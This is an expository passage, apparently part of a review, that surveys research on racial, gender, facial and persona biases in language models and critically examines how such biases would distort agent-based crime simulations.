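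They then scored each resulting model from −1 to 1 on each of 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to a prompt containing something likely to bias it. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked the model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it meant to allocate more than 74%. A model that allocates more after seeing the irrelevant number gets a positive score.

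Models with the same pretraining had more similar scores than models with the same instruction data. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are compact and well separated and close to 0 when they overlap. It was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by instruction data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. Even 0.104 is low, so much of the variation between the models had little to do with either pretraining or instruction data.

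One of the 32 was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic. On logically valid arguments, the pretrained models showed almost none, scoring 0.04 (OLMo) and −0.03 (T5). After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction-tuning datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. Instruction tuning therefore brought out a bias that an audit of the pretrained models alone would have barely detected, but the pretrained model determined its direction.

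OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, either of which could affect their biases, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining text. The researchers found the same grouping in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other people had fine-tuned, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one pair of models. Still, only the Pythia experiment changed the text while keeping everything else the same.

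Most of the 32 biases are also errors of reasoning, such as loss aversion and the framing effect, in which a model prefers a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate to the same treatment described as having a 10% mortality rate. The list includes stereotyping and in-group bias, but the main comparison pools all 32, so the result would barely change if a model lost its pretrained stereotypes but kept its habits about framing. The datasets weren't designed to remove prejudice either, so evidence on whether training can do that has to come from models whose developers tried to remove it.

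### What post-training removes

Post-training reduces prejudice in what models write. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models clearly favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged outsiders, but only some of the models with further training did. The prompts gave the models a group to speak for, so the results partly reflect that persona, but they also show that hostility to outsiders is common in models that have had only pretraining.

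A model may stop writing insults about a group and still treat its members worse. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested for this without mentioning race. They adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same speaker in two dialects. Here, a language model reads a short text in either African American English or Standardized American English and judges its author. For example, the African American English text might use "he be working" where the standard version has "he is usually working".

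In one experiment, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime. The only evidence was a text by the defendant that was unrelated to any crime. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard American English. In another experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between life imprisonment and death. They chose death for 27.7% of defendants whose text was in African American English and 22.8% of the others.

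These figures are averages over five models or model families, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, all now old. A dialect can also suggest class or region, so the differences may not be entirely about race. But the models' open statements about Black people were much more favourable than their judgements of the dialect. Training on human feedback had improved the open statements without removing the prejudice against the dialect. Raters can easily mark down a reply that insults Black people, but they are much less likely to notice that a model convicts speakers of one dialect seven percentage points more often, because each conviction looks acceptable by itself.

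Newer systems still have this problem. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes research from November 2026 in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes. Deleting the race field from a crime simulator may therefore not be enough if the offender agents talk, because the grammar of a witness statement or an overheard conversation could also indicate race.

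Hofmann and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways besides their post-training. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of one model, Meta's Llama 3 70B. The researchers wrote 9,232 prompts about associations between the words "black" and "white" and things such as weapons, guilt and unpleasantness. The explicit prompts asked, for example, how far the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". The implicit prompts asked the model to pair the words itself. The researchers adapted these from earlier work, which had found such associations in models that seem unbiased when asked directly.

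An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and it should pair "black" with the negative word about half the time on the implicit task. The table shows the share of biased answers.

| Task | Unbiased result | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit agreement | about 0% | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit pairing, "black" and "white" | about 50% | 64.1% | 91.4% |
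| Implicit pairing, prompt mentions colour | about 50% | not given | 93.6% |
| Implicit pairing, names such as DeShawn and Jake | about 50% | not given | 38.5% |

Post-training nearly eliminated the explicit bias but made the implicit bias much stronger. This seems to be because the post-trained model treated "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever it had learned about avoiding racial stereotypes had no effect. Telling the model that the words were colours barely changed its behaviour (the colour row). When the researchers used names that indicate race instead, the bias disappeared and even reversed slightly (the names row).

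Sun and colleagues tested this explanation inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. The researchers copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a new prompt that asked whether a blank referred to race or colour. The post-trained model's activations moved the answer towards colour, while the base model's moved it very slightly towards race. When the researchers instead inserted activations from a prompt plainly about race into the pairing task, the share of biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Because changing the activations changed the pairings, the evidence for the explanation is more than a correlation, although the share of biased pairings stayed well above half.

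It is less clear how much of the 91.4% concerns people rather than the colour. English speakers use "black" for gloom and guilt in phrases with no obvious connection to race, and a model that reads the word as a colour will still learn those associations. Sun and colleagues use a broad definition of bias, which includes any association that someone could plausibly understand as racial. They also always took the model's most likely answer, so the table shows how consistent the bias is, not how large.

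CrimeMind's prompts state race directly, as in "Race: Black", so the result for names is probably the better guide. It suggests that a large post-trained model may lean slightly in the other direction when race is obvious, much as some models gave emergency calls a lower priority when the prompt described the suspect as a Black man. Smaller models may be different. The post-trained Llama 3 8B gave biased answers to 61.1% of the explicit prompts, compared with 8.13% for the 70B version. CrimeMind's main model comes from another developer, but it is about as small as the 8B version, and post-training may not have removed even its open stereotypes.

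The associations that models show in word-pairing tasks may be linked to their decisions. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found implicit biases in all ten models they tested. On a scale where zero means no bias, the averages were highest for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices when the models made medical decisions. This is a correlation, and it comes from medicine rather than crime, but it is some evidence that the pairing task is relevant to decisions. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the bias, whereas *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings.

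### Criminal faces

Cesare Lombroso, who founded criminal anthropology in the nineteenth century, claimed that different kinds of criminals had different facial features. Scientists have discredited his theory, but people still judge strangers' characters by their faces, and they often agree about who looks untrustworthy. Language models that accept images now make similar judgements.

Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026), in *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, showed GPT-4o pairs of computer-generated faces. Earlier researchers had taken ten faces and altered each in steps, so that people would find some versions more trustworthy than others. Both pictures in a pair came from the same original face, so the experiment is a kind of swap test that varies facial features instead of race or nationality.

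In 540 trials, GPT-4o had to choose which of two faces belonged to the person more likely to be a serial killer, to be arrested for human trafficking or to defraud the public with a Ponzi scheme. It chose the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time. The figure rose to 91.1% when the faces differed most, and fell to 52.8%, indistinguishable from guessing, when they were most similar. Facial impressions have little or no relationship with real character, so no accurate statistic about offenders could justify these answers.

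Lehr and colleagues believe that GPT-4o most likely learned this bias from text, since faces influence how people describe a villain or a colleague. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, for example, Caesar distrusts Cassius for his "lean and hungry look". The researchers can't rule out that the model was trained on other photographs labelled for trustworthiness. But GPT-4o also made the expected choice in 66% of trials with pairs of macaque monkeys, which people had rated as nice or mean, and labels for human faces would not directly explain that result.

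The experiment's design made it easy for GPT-4o to express bias. The model had to choose one of the two faces, and the instructions told it to rely on its instincts if it was unsure. The researchers had also tried a larger set of accusations and dropped the ones GPT-4o would not answer, so the results show only how it chooses once it agrees to judge and don't measure how readily it agrees.

Newer models were no better on a related task. Asked which of two people looked more competent, GPT-4o chose the expected face 87.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 89.0%, GPT-5 94.3% and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 95.7%. Lehr and colleagues did not ask the three newer models the questions about crime. They suggest that developers have concentrated on well-known prejudices about race and gender, and that the resulting training doesn't carry over to faces. Bias about faces could still affect groups indirectly.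 The faces that people rate as more competent also look more masculine, so a model that favours them may favour men without any mention of sex.

Image generators associate certain looks with criminality. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked a Google model and an OpenAI model to alter artificial portraits so that the person looked as if they did or did not have a criminal record. The instructions ruled out mugshots and placards. The models complied with more than 97% of the requests. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell the two sets of portraits apart. Depending on the wording of the request, it was right about 71% to 77% of the time for the Google model and 86% to 87% for the OpenAI model. It did no better than chance at separating two sets made from the same request.

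Some of the difference between the sets comes from the models following the prompt. The test shows that the models associate a criminal record with a recognisable appearance, but not that they would suspect a real person who looked that way. Datta and colleagues don't break down the criminal portraits by ethnic group, so the experiment is evidence of a stereotype about criminals rather than of group bias.

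The researchers found that post-training can block a judgement in one form and allow it in another. The Google and OpenAI models both refused more than 90% of requests to pick out which of two people was more likely to be gay. Yet the Google model almost never refused to make a face look gay or straight, and the OpenAI model complied with most such requests. When the models wrote a character sketch of each altered portrait, without being told how it had been altered, they gave the "gay" versions jobs in fashion and theatre more often. A simulator that generated portraits of its agents and then had a model describe them could pick up stereotypes about crime in the same way, even if the model refused to guess who was a criminal.

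### The argument from base rates

Some differences in crime rates between groups are real. Men commit more violent crime than women, as both victims' accounts and police records show. A forecaster who knows only a person's group should use that group's base rate, which is the share of its members who do the thing being predicted. One could therefore argue that a model that gives men a higher probability of violence is accurate, and that forcing it to treat everyone alike would make a simulation worse.

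This defence works only if the model's figure matches the real base rate, which pretraining doesn't guarantee. In the invented region, a model trained on the newspapers would learn that Islanders steal more than Mainlanders, when they actually steal less. Researchers have to check whether a learned association is accurate. Nguyen and Lin checked Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of Los Angeles neighbourhoods and found that the stereotype was not a good summary of police data.

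Police data may also give the wrong base rate. For a group $g$,

$$\text{recorded rate}_g = \text{offending rate}_g \times \text{chance of a record}_g$$

if each offence leads to at most one record. One group can therefore look more criminal than another that offends equally often, just as Northside looked worse than Southside. The size of this problem depends on the crime. Police learn of nearly all homicides and very few shop thefts, so a recorded difference in homicide is much better evidence than one in shoplifting.

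Even a perfectly measured base rate is the wrong number for most of a simulator's decisions, because the prompt contains more than the person's group. In the invented region, 6% of Mainlanders steal and 4% of Islanders do. Suppose the only cause is where they shop. In shops without guards 10% of customers steal, whichever group they belong to, and in shops with guards 2% do. Half of the Mainlanders use unguarded shops, but only a quarter of the Islanders do. The group averages are then

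$$0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 2\% = 6\%$$

for Mainlanders and

$$0.25 \times 10\% + 0.75 \times 2\% = 4\%$$

for Islanders.

If the prompt places someone in an unguarded shop, the right answer is 10% whether that person is a Mainlander or an Islander. A model that raises its estimate to 15% for a Mainlander, because it has learned that Mainlanders steal 1.5 times as often, counts the missing guard twice. A swap test would detect this. A model that passed the test by treating both groups the same in each decision could still produce 60 thefts by Mainlanders and 40 by Islanders, if the researcher sent the right number of each to the unguarded shops.

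In real data, a difference between groups often remains after researchers account for everything they measured. It may come from something they didn't measure, such as age or unemployment, or it may be a real difference in behaviour. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would use it either way. A researcher who wants to include the difference in a simulation can take a rate from a named source, write it into the code and rerun the simulation without it. If the difference is instead left in a language model's weights, nobody knows its size or source or can switch it off.

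Applying the rate to a real person is harder to justify. A store detective who followed every Mainlander because of the 6% figure would follow 94 people who steal nothing for every 6 who do. The detective would learn more from whether the shop has a guard, which shifts the risk between 2% and 10%. A customer's origin adds no information once the detective knows the shop.

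## What changes when the model speaks as a member of a group

A model that plays a criminologist judges Mainlanders from outside, as does a store detective who follows them. When an in-character prompt has the model play a Mainlander, it must write what a member of the group would say and do, and it can get this badly wrong without insulting the group.

### How an identity affects every word

A persona adds words to the prompt, and every later word depends on them. If $i$ is the identity, $s$ the situation and $w_1 \ldots w_N$ the reply, the probability of the whole reply is

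$$P(w_1 \ldots w_N \mid i, s) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} p_\theta(w_n \mid i, s, w_1 \ldots w_{n-1})$$

The identity can affect the probability of every word in a reply, and these small effects can multiply. If "You are a Mainlander" made each word of a 20-word reply 5% more likely, the whole reply would become about 2.7 times as likely ($1.05^{20}$). The model's own words also become part of the context. Once a reply begins "As a Mainlander, I", most of the natural ways to finish the sentence involve a generalisation about Mainlanders.

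Dan's identity is also in the context when a model judges him, but it may have a different effect there. In *Unmasking Implicit Bias*, Tan and Lee (2025) varied the identities of both people in a conversation. They had GPT-4o write 100 short scenes in ten settings, including criminal justice and housing. In each scene, Alex approaches Blake, and one of five small models replies as Blake. They then measured how much each reply differed in meaning from the one the model gave when neither character had a stated identity.

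Blake's identity changed the replies more than Alex's did, partly by design, because the prompt told the model to adopt Blake's persona. Even so, a swap test on how a model judges Dan can't replace one on how it plays him. The replies also tended to change least when the characters were middle-aged, white, native-born and not disabled, so a prompt without a persona doesn't produce a neutral speaker.

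In half of the scenes, Blake had power over Alex, for example as a supervisor whose approval Alex needed. For all five models, the quality of the replies varied more between identities in these scenes, by 9.5% to 55.5%. Crime simulations include many such encounters, since police officers and guards have power over the people they stop. But the quality ratings came from another language model, which agreed only moderately with human judges. The scenes with and without a power gap also had different storylines, so power may not explain the whole increase.

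A model that speaks as a member of a group can judge that group differently. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) asked seven models questions that often didn't contain enough information to identify the person concerned. When the right answer was "unknown", models with a persona named the persona's own group unusually often. Most of these answers contradicted the stereotype, so the models looked less biased against that group but were less accurate about it.

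### Exam questions in character

The best-known early evidence on personas comes from *Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023), which tested four models on 24 datasets of exam questions in subjects such as maths, law, medicine and programming. The models answered as 19 personas, including "an Asian person", "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", although the correct answers did not depend on the persona.

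In tests of two models that are now obsolete, 80% of ChatGPT-3.5's personas and 42% of GPT-4-Turbo's scored significantly lower than the persona "a human" on at least one dataset. ChatGPT-3.5's largest gap was between the physically disabled and able-bodied personas. The disabled persona scored 33% lower on average, and the difference was significant on 23 of the 24 datasets.

ChatGPT-3.5 rejected the idea that a physical disability affects mathematical ability when asked directly, but in character it declined to do calculations because it was "a physically-disabled person". Such refusals made up 58% of that persona's errors. The dialect experiments showed the same split between open statements and hidden stereotypes, but here the model applied the stereotype to the character it was playing.

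Refusals are easy to spot, so Gupta and colleagues also compared personas on only the questions the model answered as both. Large gaps remained. On college maths, for example, the model scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter. The replies contained ordinary mistakes, and a reader could not tell from them that the persona was the cause.

The headline percentages are less informative than these examples, because a persona counts as biased if it shows a significant drop on just one of 24 datasets. If each comparison had a 2.5% chance of showing such a drop by chance, a persona with no real effect would show at least one 46% of the time. Chance can't explain a gap on 23 datasets, but it might account for part of the 42% for GPT-4-Turbo. One of the three persona instructions also told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona, which is nearly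 a request to guess what a group is good at.

The gaps for race and gender, the two attributes in CrimeMind's profiles, were generally smaller than those for disability and religion. The African persona did significantly worse than "a human" on four datasets. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant drop overall.

### A card game without a control

In *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, Cao, Sun and Yue (2025) tested three models as agents, which have to take a series of actions rather than just answer exam questions. The tasks were household chores in a text-based world, online shopping, a card game, computer commands and database queries. They used 23 personas based on gender, race or origin, religion and profession.

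The largest drop was in the card game, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 71.2 without a persona and 45.0 when the prompt said the model was from Africa. Cao and colleagues call this a 26.2% degradation, but it is 26.2 points, or 37% of the original score. They conclude that personas bring out stereotypes that interfere with the model's reasoning.

That conclusion needs a control that the experiment lacks. The researchers assigned each persona through an invented exchange, in which a user gives the model a role and the model offers to help. The baseline left out the whole exchange. The fall therefore combines two effects:

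$$s_{\text{Africa}} - s_{\text{none}} = (s_{\text{person}} - s_{\text{none}}) + (s_{\text{Africa}} - s_{\text{person}})$$

Here $s_{\text{person}}$ is the score the model would get in the same exchange if it were given a neutral role such as "a person". The first bracket is the effect of adding any persona, and the second is the effect of the African identity. Nobody measured $s_{\text{person}}$ for the card game, but the scores for the other personas give some idea of it.

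| Model | No persona | "White" | "Black" | "from Africa" | "Black" minus "White" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 66.7 | 70.9 | 70.6 | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.2 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 45.0 | −11.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 61.7 | 37.9 | 45.8 | 45.5 | +7.9 |

All six race and origin personas lowered the scores of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3. The "White" persona lowered Qwen3's score by 23.8 points, more than the "Black" persona did, and prejudice against Black people can't explain that. Much of the drop in these two models probably comes from adding a persona of any kind. DeepSeek, however, scored higher with the "White" persona than at baseline, and 32 points higher than with the "from Africa" persona. A general persona effect would lower both scores, so the particular identity seems to matter for DeepSeek.

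Chance may also play a part, and Cao and colleagues give no margins of error to help rule it out. Every score in the household task is an even number, which is what 50 tasks worth two points each would produce. If so, a four-point change, which the paper marks as an effect, would be a difference of two tasks.

Other experiments give conflicting results on how much adding any persona matters. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, the persona "a human" scored about the same as no persona. Luz de Araujo and Roth tried 30 versions of "a helpful assistant", and most results stayed close to the baseline, while results for their 162 other personas varied much more. But chatbots already behave like helpful assistants, so this control tests a change of wording more than a change of identity. By contrast, *Principled Personas* (2025) found that irrelevant details in a persona, such as names and colours,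 often lowered performance, even in the largest models.

An auditor of a crime simulator should therefore compare a Black Dan, a white Dan, and a Dan whose race is unspecified. An auditor who compares only a Black Dan with a prompt that has no persona could mistake the effect of role-play itself for racial bias.

### Flattened groups

Flattening means that the simulated members of a group are more alike than the real ones, which can happen even when the group's average is right. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four language models with 3,200 people on questions about daily life, politics and other subjects. The comparison covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability.

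Some human participants answered as members of a group and others imitated a group they didn't belong to. Wang and colleagues then told each model to "speak from the perspective of" the same identities and collected 100 replies to each question for each identity. Within nearly every identity, the models' replies varied less than people's. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions in 100 replies.

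The models also tended to sound like outsiders imitating the group. On experience and politics, their replies as a non-binary person or a person with impaired vision often resembled outsiders' imitations more than members' own answers. One model, discussing immigration as a person with impaired vision, wrote that it regretted being unable to "visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". The problem extended beyond minorities. On the question about daily life, the "White person" replies were closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons.

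Wang and colleagues attribute this to what training text omits. Authors rarely state their own race or disability, so a phrase such as "a White person" mostly appears in text about white people, often written by someone else. An in-character prompt can therefore make the model draw on text about a group when the researcher wanted it to write as a member would. This could be worse for offenders, since "a Black man" may appear far more often in crime reports than in a shoplifter's own account of a theft. Names such as Darnell Pierre brought the replies closer to those of Black participants in most cases, probably because authors' names often appear beside their writing.

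Wang and colleagues' explanation of flattening is less convincing. They blame the training loss, which they say favours the more likely output. But in the invented newspapers, the loss was lowest when the model gave "islands" a probability of 60%, its true share, rather than 100%. A model that learned such shares perfectly and sampled words in those proportions would reproduce the variety in its training text. Post-training is a more likely cause, because it pushes the model towards the replies that raters prefer. *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) links it to a loss of diversity. Wang and colleagues did find flat replies from a model whose trainers had removed moralising examples, but that model had still had instruction training, which is a form of post-training.

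Researchers can try to restore variety by raising a setting called the temperature, $T$, which makes unlikely words more likely. If a word has probability $p_k$, the software draws it with a probability proportional to $p_k^{1/T}$. When Wang and colleagues raised $T$ from 1 to 1.4, GPT-4's replies turned into nonsense before their meaning became as varied as that of people's replies.

Flattening can make a policing experiment misleading even when total crime is right. Suppose 10 people in a group of 100 steal half the times they enter a shop and the other 90 never steal. If everyone visits once, the group commits five thefts on average. A flattened simulation might give all 100 people a 5% chance of stealing per visit, which produces the same average. Given enough visits to identify them, arresting the ten most active thieves would eliminate theft in the real group, but in the simulation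 it would reduce theft by only a tenth.

### Caricature

A caricature makes a persona recognisable by exaggerating the traits that supposedly set the group apart. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) developed a test for this. They had GPT-4 write online forum comments as 15 personas on a range of topics. For each persona $p$ and topic $t$, they compared three sets of comments: the persona on the topic, $S_{p,t}$; an unspecified person on the topic, $S_t$; and the persona with no topic, $S_p$.

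They first checked whether a classifier could tell $S_{p,t}$ from $S_t$. If not, the persona had no distinctive voice and couldn't be a caricature. They then drew an axis $V$ from words typical of the topic to words typical of the persona, and calculated

$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}{\cos(S_p, V) - \cos(S_t, V)}$$

where each cosine is the average similarity between a set of replies and the axis. A score of 0 means that the persona discusses the topic much as anyone would. A score of 1 means that it talks as though it had no topic except itself. Asked about computers and electronics, for example, the non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism.

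In the forum setting, the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores, while the man and woman personas had low ones. Personas with low scores can still be stereotyped. When given no topic, the "woman" persona praised a new vacuum cleaner, and Cheng and colleagues found other gender stereotypes in its replies.

Cheng and colleagues found less caricature when personas wrote about specific topics than when they wrote about general ones. This is mildly encouraging for crime simulators, since a prompt like "there is a jar of coffee in your hand and the guard is at the far door" is much more specific than a topic like "health". But the study measured what the personas wrote, and the result may not extend to how an offender agent acts.

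### Personas with little effect

Personas have a much weaker effect on some tasks. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) asked three models to classify 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and to pick out the words that justified each label (the "rationales"). Each model did this with no persona and with 21 personas, reasoning in character before it answered.

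Yang and colleagues measured agreement between the personas with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Among the race personas it was 0.84 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.83 for Mistral-Medium and 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, and the figures for the gender personas were similar. Political personas disagreed more, especially in Mistral-Medium, where the coefficient was 0.57.

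The personas could change a model's style without changing its labels much. Mistral's reasoning scored 87 for readability when it played a person without formal education and 28 when it played a highly educated one, where higher scores mean easier text. Its education personas still mostly agreed on the labels, with an agreement score of 0.84. All three models exaggerated how harmful the posts were with every persona, possibly because post-training had made them cautious in a way that personas couldn't change.

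The researchers also had answers from real people of different ages and ethnic groups on two other tasks, commonsense questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Giving a model the matching persona did not significantly improve its agreement with the matching group, and it sometimes made Qwen3 worse. This is better evidence against the personas than their high agreement with each other, which is expected on film reviews because people of any background can usually tell praise from criticism.

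The hate-speech task shows a general persona effect like the one in the card game. Eleven of the 21 personas made Mistral's labels significantly more accurate, while 16 made Qwen3's significantly less accurate. No persona significantly improved the choice of rationales.

A persona might have little effect because the model doesn't know how groups differ, or because it doesn't use what it knows. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) examined both possibilities in Mistral-7B with data from American opinion surveys. Replacing the entire identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error. Yet in parts of the network, the distances between groups partly matched the real differences in opinion, with a correlation of up to 0.63 for groups based on age and party, but only 0.21 to 0.32 for race and religion. The model therefore made little use of what it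 had learned about age and politics, and had learned less about race and religion.

*Stable Behavior, Limited Variation* (2026) reports a similar result. It used 1,200 agents with 24 different personas to judge the sentiment of urban images. Agents with the same persona gave very consistent answers, but combining five runs without a persona worked at least as well.

A faithful persona should often change the model's answer only slightly and leave plenty of disagreement within the group. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier in which attributes such as gender, age and education explained less than 10% of the variation in how people annotated text in most subjective tasks.

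Flattening can make a small, accurate difference look like a stereotype. Suppose two groups differ by 0.2 points on a scale of caution, and individuals within each group vary with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a random member of the more cautious group has a 56% chance of being more cautious than a random member of the other group. A model that keeps the 0.2-point gap but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.2 raises that chance to 76%. The group averages would still match survey data, but group membership would predict individual behaviour far too well.

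### An offender agent with a race and a gender

Dan has only a few options in the shop, so his decision is more like labeling hate speech than writing a forum comment. His race may therefore affect how he talks more than whether he steals. A researcher who counted only thefts could miss that a Black Dan talked like a caricature, or could overestimate the bias in the decisions after reading only the transcripts.

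However, even simple choices can depend on the identity a current model is given. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations, with 20 personas for each group. They found 506 cases in which the choice differed significantly by race, gender or political ideology. Because they searched for such cases and rewrote scenarios that showed no difference, this number is a poor measure of how common the problem is. They also had a language model write each persona's background and personality, so some of the differences may have originated in those descriptions.

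In one case directly relevant to crime, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. In a simulation based on routine activity theory, this would make women better guardians and could reduce crime around them, even if the offenders' decisions were unbiased. When Alexander and colleagues showed their cases to members of the public, one participant objected that the agents made women seem too fearful, while another found the behaviour realistic. People can easily find a stereotype believable, so researchers need data on what real women do.

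*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) reports that the narrative framing of a task can override persona instructions, so the story around an agent may matter more than its identity. If a prompt presents every scene as the start of a crime, agents of all races may steal too often, and the swap test would find no group bias. Adding more personal details doesn't reliably fix this. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), one to three well-chosen attributes gave the best agreement with people, and the full set never helped.

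Race and gender also need testing together. Gupta and colleagues found that combining two personas could strengthen or weaken the bias. For example, if being Black raised a simulated man's probability of theft by four percentage points and lowered a simulated woman's by four, a test that pooled equal numbers of men and women would show no effect of race.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that Gemma-7B refused 28.7% of prompts as a "black person" and 3.0% as an "african-american person". If a simulator recorded each refusal as a decision not to steal, and the model otherwise stole 16% of the time under either label, the recorded theft rate would be 11.4% for the "black" agents and 15.5% for the "african-american" ones. Over 50 steps, the simulator would record 5.7 and 7.8 thefts per agent, respectively, a gap caused entirely by the choice of label.

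## How models simulate wrongdoing, and how far they miss

If a model refused to play any thief and the simulator logged each refusal as a decision not to steal, the simulation would record far too few thefts by every group, even though a swap test would find no group bias. A model can also err the other way, making its characters steal at nearly every chance, whatever nationality the prompt gives them.

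A simulation loses fidelity whether the model offends too often or too rarely. A company that sells a chatbot may want a model that never portrays a crime, but a criminologist can't use that model to study offenders. To tell which way a model errs, a researcher must know how often real people offend in the same situation, and most studies of simulated crime lack that figure.

### National crime rates from three scenes

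In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the crime rates of four countries. They created 10,000 simulated adults for each country and drew each one's age, sex, education, income, drug use and gang contact from national statistics. The paper identifies the countries only as A, B, C and D, where A and B are rich and C and D are developing.

Their prompt calls the model "a character simulation system", describes the character in the first person and asks for "the most likely behavior", so it is partly an in-character prompt and partly a request for a forecast. The model answers with a single letter and gives no reasons.

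Each agent faced three scenes. In the theft scene, someone who craves luxury sees a handbag they can't afford, and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer on someone, laughs when asked to apologize and shoves them. The person who was shoved has already grabbed a bottle, and can walk away, call security or hit the stranger. In the third scene, someone short of money in a foreign city is offered cash for sex.

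The table compares police records with the choices of two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The recorded figures are offences per 100 people, and the simulated figures are the percentage of agents that chose the crime.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, recorded | 1.35 | 1.57 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Theft, Llama | 1.03 | 1.59 | 0.10 | 2.41 |
| Theft, Qwen | 1.16 | 1.79 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
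| Assault, recorded | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Assault, Llama | 11.99 | 7.13 | 36.24 | 41.00 |
| Assault, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 2.17 |

For assault in Country A, Qwen's figure almost equals the recorded one, while Llama's is about 48 times Qwen's. The researchers used the same bar scene for both models and drew the profiles in the same way, so at most one model can be right about how often people would commit assault there. The two nearly agree on theft in Country A, so Llama isn't more likely to choose every kind of crime.

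Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Llama overestimates assault, but they describe its estimates overall as reasonable for most countries. That description is hard to accept for assault, where Llama's figure is more than 40 times the recorded one in Countries A and B, and more than a thousand times in C and D.

### One scene against a year of records

Qwen's close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two numbers measure different things. The simulated figure is the share of people who choose a crime in one tempting scene. The recorded figure is a yearly rate per person. If $k$ is the number of times a year that the average person meets such a scene, $p$ the chance that they offend when they do, and $r$ the chance that police record the offence, then

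$$\text{recorded rate} = k \times p \times r$$

The simulation estimates only $p$. Comparing $p$ directly with the recorded rate assumes that $k \times r$ equals 1.

For assault, that assumption is implausible. American survey data suggest that police learn of about half of violent victimizations, which would put $r$ at about 0.5. If Qwen's $p$ of 0.25% were right, the average person in Country A would need about two confrontations a year in which they faced a stranger while holding a bottle. Most people probably never have one. If the average were one every 23 years, the correct $p$ would be 12%, and Llama would be the accurate model.

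Police records of assault also include violence at home and in the street, which a bar scene can't represent, so the comparison doesn't show which model is more faithful. Researchers would need evidence of how real bar confrontations end, perhaps from interviews or camera footage.

### Who commits the simulated crimes

The averages also hide an odd split between agents who used drugs and agents who didn't. In Country A, a quarter of the agents used drugs. In Qwen's simulation, 4.39% of these drug users stole the handbag, but none of the roughly 7,500 non-users stole it or chose the assault or the sex work.

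The national theft rate therefore depends almost entirely on one line of the profile:

$$0.25 \times 4.39\% \approx 1.1\%$$

If the statistics had put drug use in Country A at 10%, the same behaviour would have produced a theft rate of 0.44%, a third of the recorded rate. Qwen's near-perfect results for Country C have a similar explanation. Official figures there put drug use at about 5 people in 10,000, so the simulation contained only a handful of users, who committed all three thefts and the only assault. Qwen may therefore have matched Country C's crime rates without having learned them, because it made drug users the criminals and the official figures kept their number small.

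This is an extreme case of the flattening of groups, and it would invalidate a policy experiment. A simulated treatment programme that ended drug use would also end all theft and assault in Country A, but in reality people who take no drugs commit both.

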